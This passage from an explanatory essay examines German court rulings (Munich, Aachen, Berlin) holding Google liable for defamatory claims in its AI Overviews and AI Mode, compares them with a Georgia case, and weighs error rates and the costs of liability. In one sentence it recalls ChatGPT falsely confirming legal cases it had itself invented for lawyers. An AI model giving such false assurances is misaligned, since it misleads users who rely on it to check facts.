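Because the court treated the overview as Google's own statement, Google also had to prove that factual claims this damaging were probably true. It cited customer reviews complaining about unfulfilled subscriptions and poor service, but the court held that a few reviews by unknown people weren't enough. So Google can lose a case even over a claim with some support online, because it has restated the complaint as a fact.

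### "Users can check the links"

Google's lawyers also told the court that sensible users know they mustn't trust AI blindly, and that the links let them check. The court accepted that users might be able to check, but didn't accept that this excused Google. German courts already hold newspapers responsible for false headlines that make sense on their own, since some people read only the front page. An overview also makes sense on its own, and this one contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to open all the links.

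This fits how people behave, since few open the links. A Frankfurt court had already found in September 2025 that overviews make users "less inclined to click on the subsequent search results", according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit*. Checking the links might not have helped much here either. The law firm's warning described a real scam, and anyone who opened it would have just read in the overview that the publisher was connected to that scam.

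A more prominent disclaimer might have addressed the court's point that the overview contained no hint of unreliability, but it would have done little for the publishers, who needed readers to disbelieve one particular claim. Google's system later added a sentence telling readers not to confuse the two companies, which helped the publishers much more than "AI can make mistakes" could have.

The Georgia and Munich courts were also answering different legal questions.

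| | Georgia | Munich |
|---|---|---|
| What the plaintiff wanted | Damages | An order to stop repeating the claims |
| Did the plaintiff have to prove fault? | Yes | No |
| Who could read the claim | One journalist, who didn't believe it | Anyone who ran the search |
| Warnings | Repeated warnings to the journalist | None in the overview's text |

An American court might have ruled against the publishers if they couldn't prove negligence or a loss, although Google's handling of their complaint would have helped their case. The Munich judges didn't have to decide whether Google owed anyone money.

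### Liability without an error rate

Neither court set a limit on how often an AI system may be wrong. After the Munich ruling, Google said in a statement quoted by ASIS that the "overwhelming majority" of its overviews were accurate. That may well be true, but it was no defence, just as a newspaper can't excuse a false accusation by pointing out that the rest of the paper was correct.

Suppose that only one overview in a million falsely accuses somebody of something serious. At the lower of the two display rates used earlier, about 78 million searches an hour show an overview, which would mean about 1,900 false accusations a day. The overviews could be far more accurate than the links below them, and Google could still lose a case over any one of those accusations.

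This makes sense because the person harmed by the error doesn't benefit from the accuracy. Readers may accept a few wrong answers in return for many quick and correct ones, but the publisher gets nothing in return and never agreed to the trade.

Most errors, however, create no liability of this kind. An overview that says cooked rice keeps for a week damages nobody's reputation, so neither ruling would help a reader who got food poisoning. She would need a different legal claim, and Wachter and colleagues found few European rules that would give her one. A system could also get every film date wrong without defaming anyone. Defamation law therefore can't replace a standard of accuracy, even if it makes companies more careful about naming people.

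### The appeal and the Aachen decision

Google announced in June 2026 that it would appeal the Munich ruling. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) quotes the company describing the errors as "specific and narrow" and not about how overviews work in general. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit concerning false AI-generated statements in AI Overviews* (2026) lists the injunction as in force since 28 May.

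A second German court has already followed the Munich reasoning, in a case about AI Mode, the part of Google's search that answers questions at greater length. According to *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), a doctor who had until recently been a professor at a university hospital learned from a colleague in August what came up when people searched for his name with the German word for being released from one's duties. AI Mode attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment disputes that belonged to a different former professor.

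The doctor complained to Google the same day, and Google told him it would take no action. Google kept to that decision after a lawyer's letter in September, and searches with other words produced similar texts. On 24 September the Regional Court in Aachen banned the statements, less than four weeks after the doctor had learned of them.

The Aachen judges remarked that Google could easily have checked the statements by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI, which they thought would have identified the statements as false. As a general method this is optimistic, since ChatGPT wrongly confirmed the cases it had invented for the American lawyers. The doctor had at least supplied specific facts to check, but it would be safer for a person at Google to check them.

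German courts don't treat every AI answer as the company's own statement. On 1 June a Berlin court rejected a perfume maker's trademark complaint about AI texts that named cheaper imitations of its products. According to SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), the court saw the texts as a search format because they stayed close to the ordinary results and linked every statement to one of them. The law firm doesn't think the Berlin and Munich decisions necessarily contradict each other. It thinks a court is more likely to treat a text as the provider's own the further the text goes beyond its sources and the more it evaluates them.

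That gives companies a good reason to make overviews follow their sources. It could also reward overviews for accurately repeating false sources, as Google's did when it reported Thomas Germain's made-up hot-dog-eating victory.

### Would companies withdraw useful products?

The main worry about the Munich ruling is that no company can guarantee that its AI will never make a false accusation. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) notes that Google could remove overviews in Germany and keep its search engine, but a chatbot without answers is no longer a product. Some companies might leave any country that adopted the rule. The article also cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who thinks liability could make many uses of AI agents commercially unviable.

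If an AI lawyer is profitable only because other people bear the cost of its mistakes, losing it may do little harm. Abbott would reply that the human lawyers who replaced it might make more mistakes and pay for fewer of them. Which view is right depends on how AI and human lawyers compare, and on how much the liability would cost.

Google raised the same worry at the Munich hearing, but the judges noted that the company offered nothing to support it. Google was still offering AI Mode in Germany in late August, three months after the ruling. That isn't strong evidence against the worry, since a company might wait for its appeal before withdrawing anything.

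How much Google would have to check depends largely on when the duty to check begins. If it had to check every overview in advance, it would have to check almost 1.9 billion a day at the lower display rate. If it had to check only after a complaint, and one victim in a hundred complained, the 1,900 false accusations in the example would lead to 19 complaints a day, which a small team could handle. The Munich judges left open whether the duty begins only with a complaint, because the publishers had complained and Google hadn't checked. In Aachen, too, the judges relied partly on Google's knowledge of the error and its refusal to act.

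Correcting an AI answer is harder than removing a link, however, because the same accusation can return in different words, as happened to the doctor. The Munich court held that the danger of repetition remained even after the overview had changed, because Google couldn't rule out that its algorithms would produce the claims again. Each successful complaint may therefore require Google to keep checking its AI answers about that person.

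A company might also respond by making its AI avoid criticizing anyone by name. Some businesses do trap customers in subscriptions, and people who search for them need the warning. Google's users would still have the links, but someone who asked a chatbot might get no warning. Courts could reduce this danger by protecting answers that accurately attribute an accusation to a reliable source and state whether the accused business disputes it.

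Supporters of liability think a company that claims authority for its AI's answers should also accept responsibility for them. Live Science's *Free speech in the age of AI*, an opinion piece, argues that a system that offers a single authoritative answer should carry a duty of care, while one that only points to sources should keep the protection search engines have. Competition alone won't ensure that care, because the person an AI system defames may not be a customer.

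A rule that makes companies liable only after a complaint would still leave some victims without a remedy. The doctor found out only because a colleague happened to search for his name, and he couldn't have known how many patients or employers had done so before. If companies also had to pay for provable losses from before a complaint, Google would have a reason to compare an overview with its sources before displaying it. It could limit that check to answers that accuse a named person or business of wrongdoing, which probably appear in a small share of searches.
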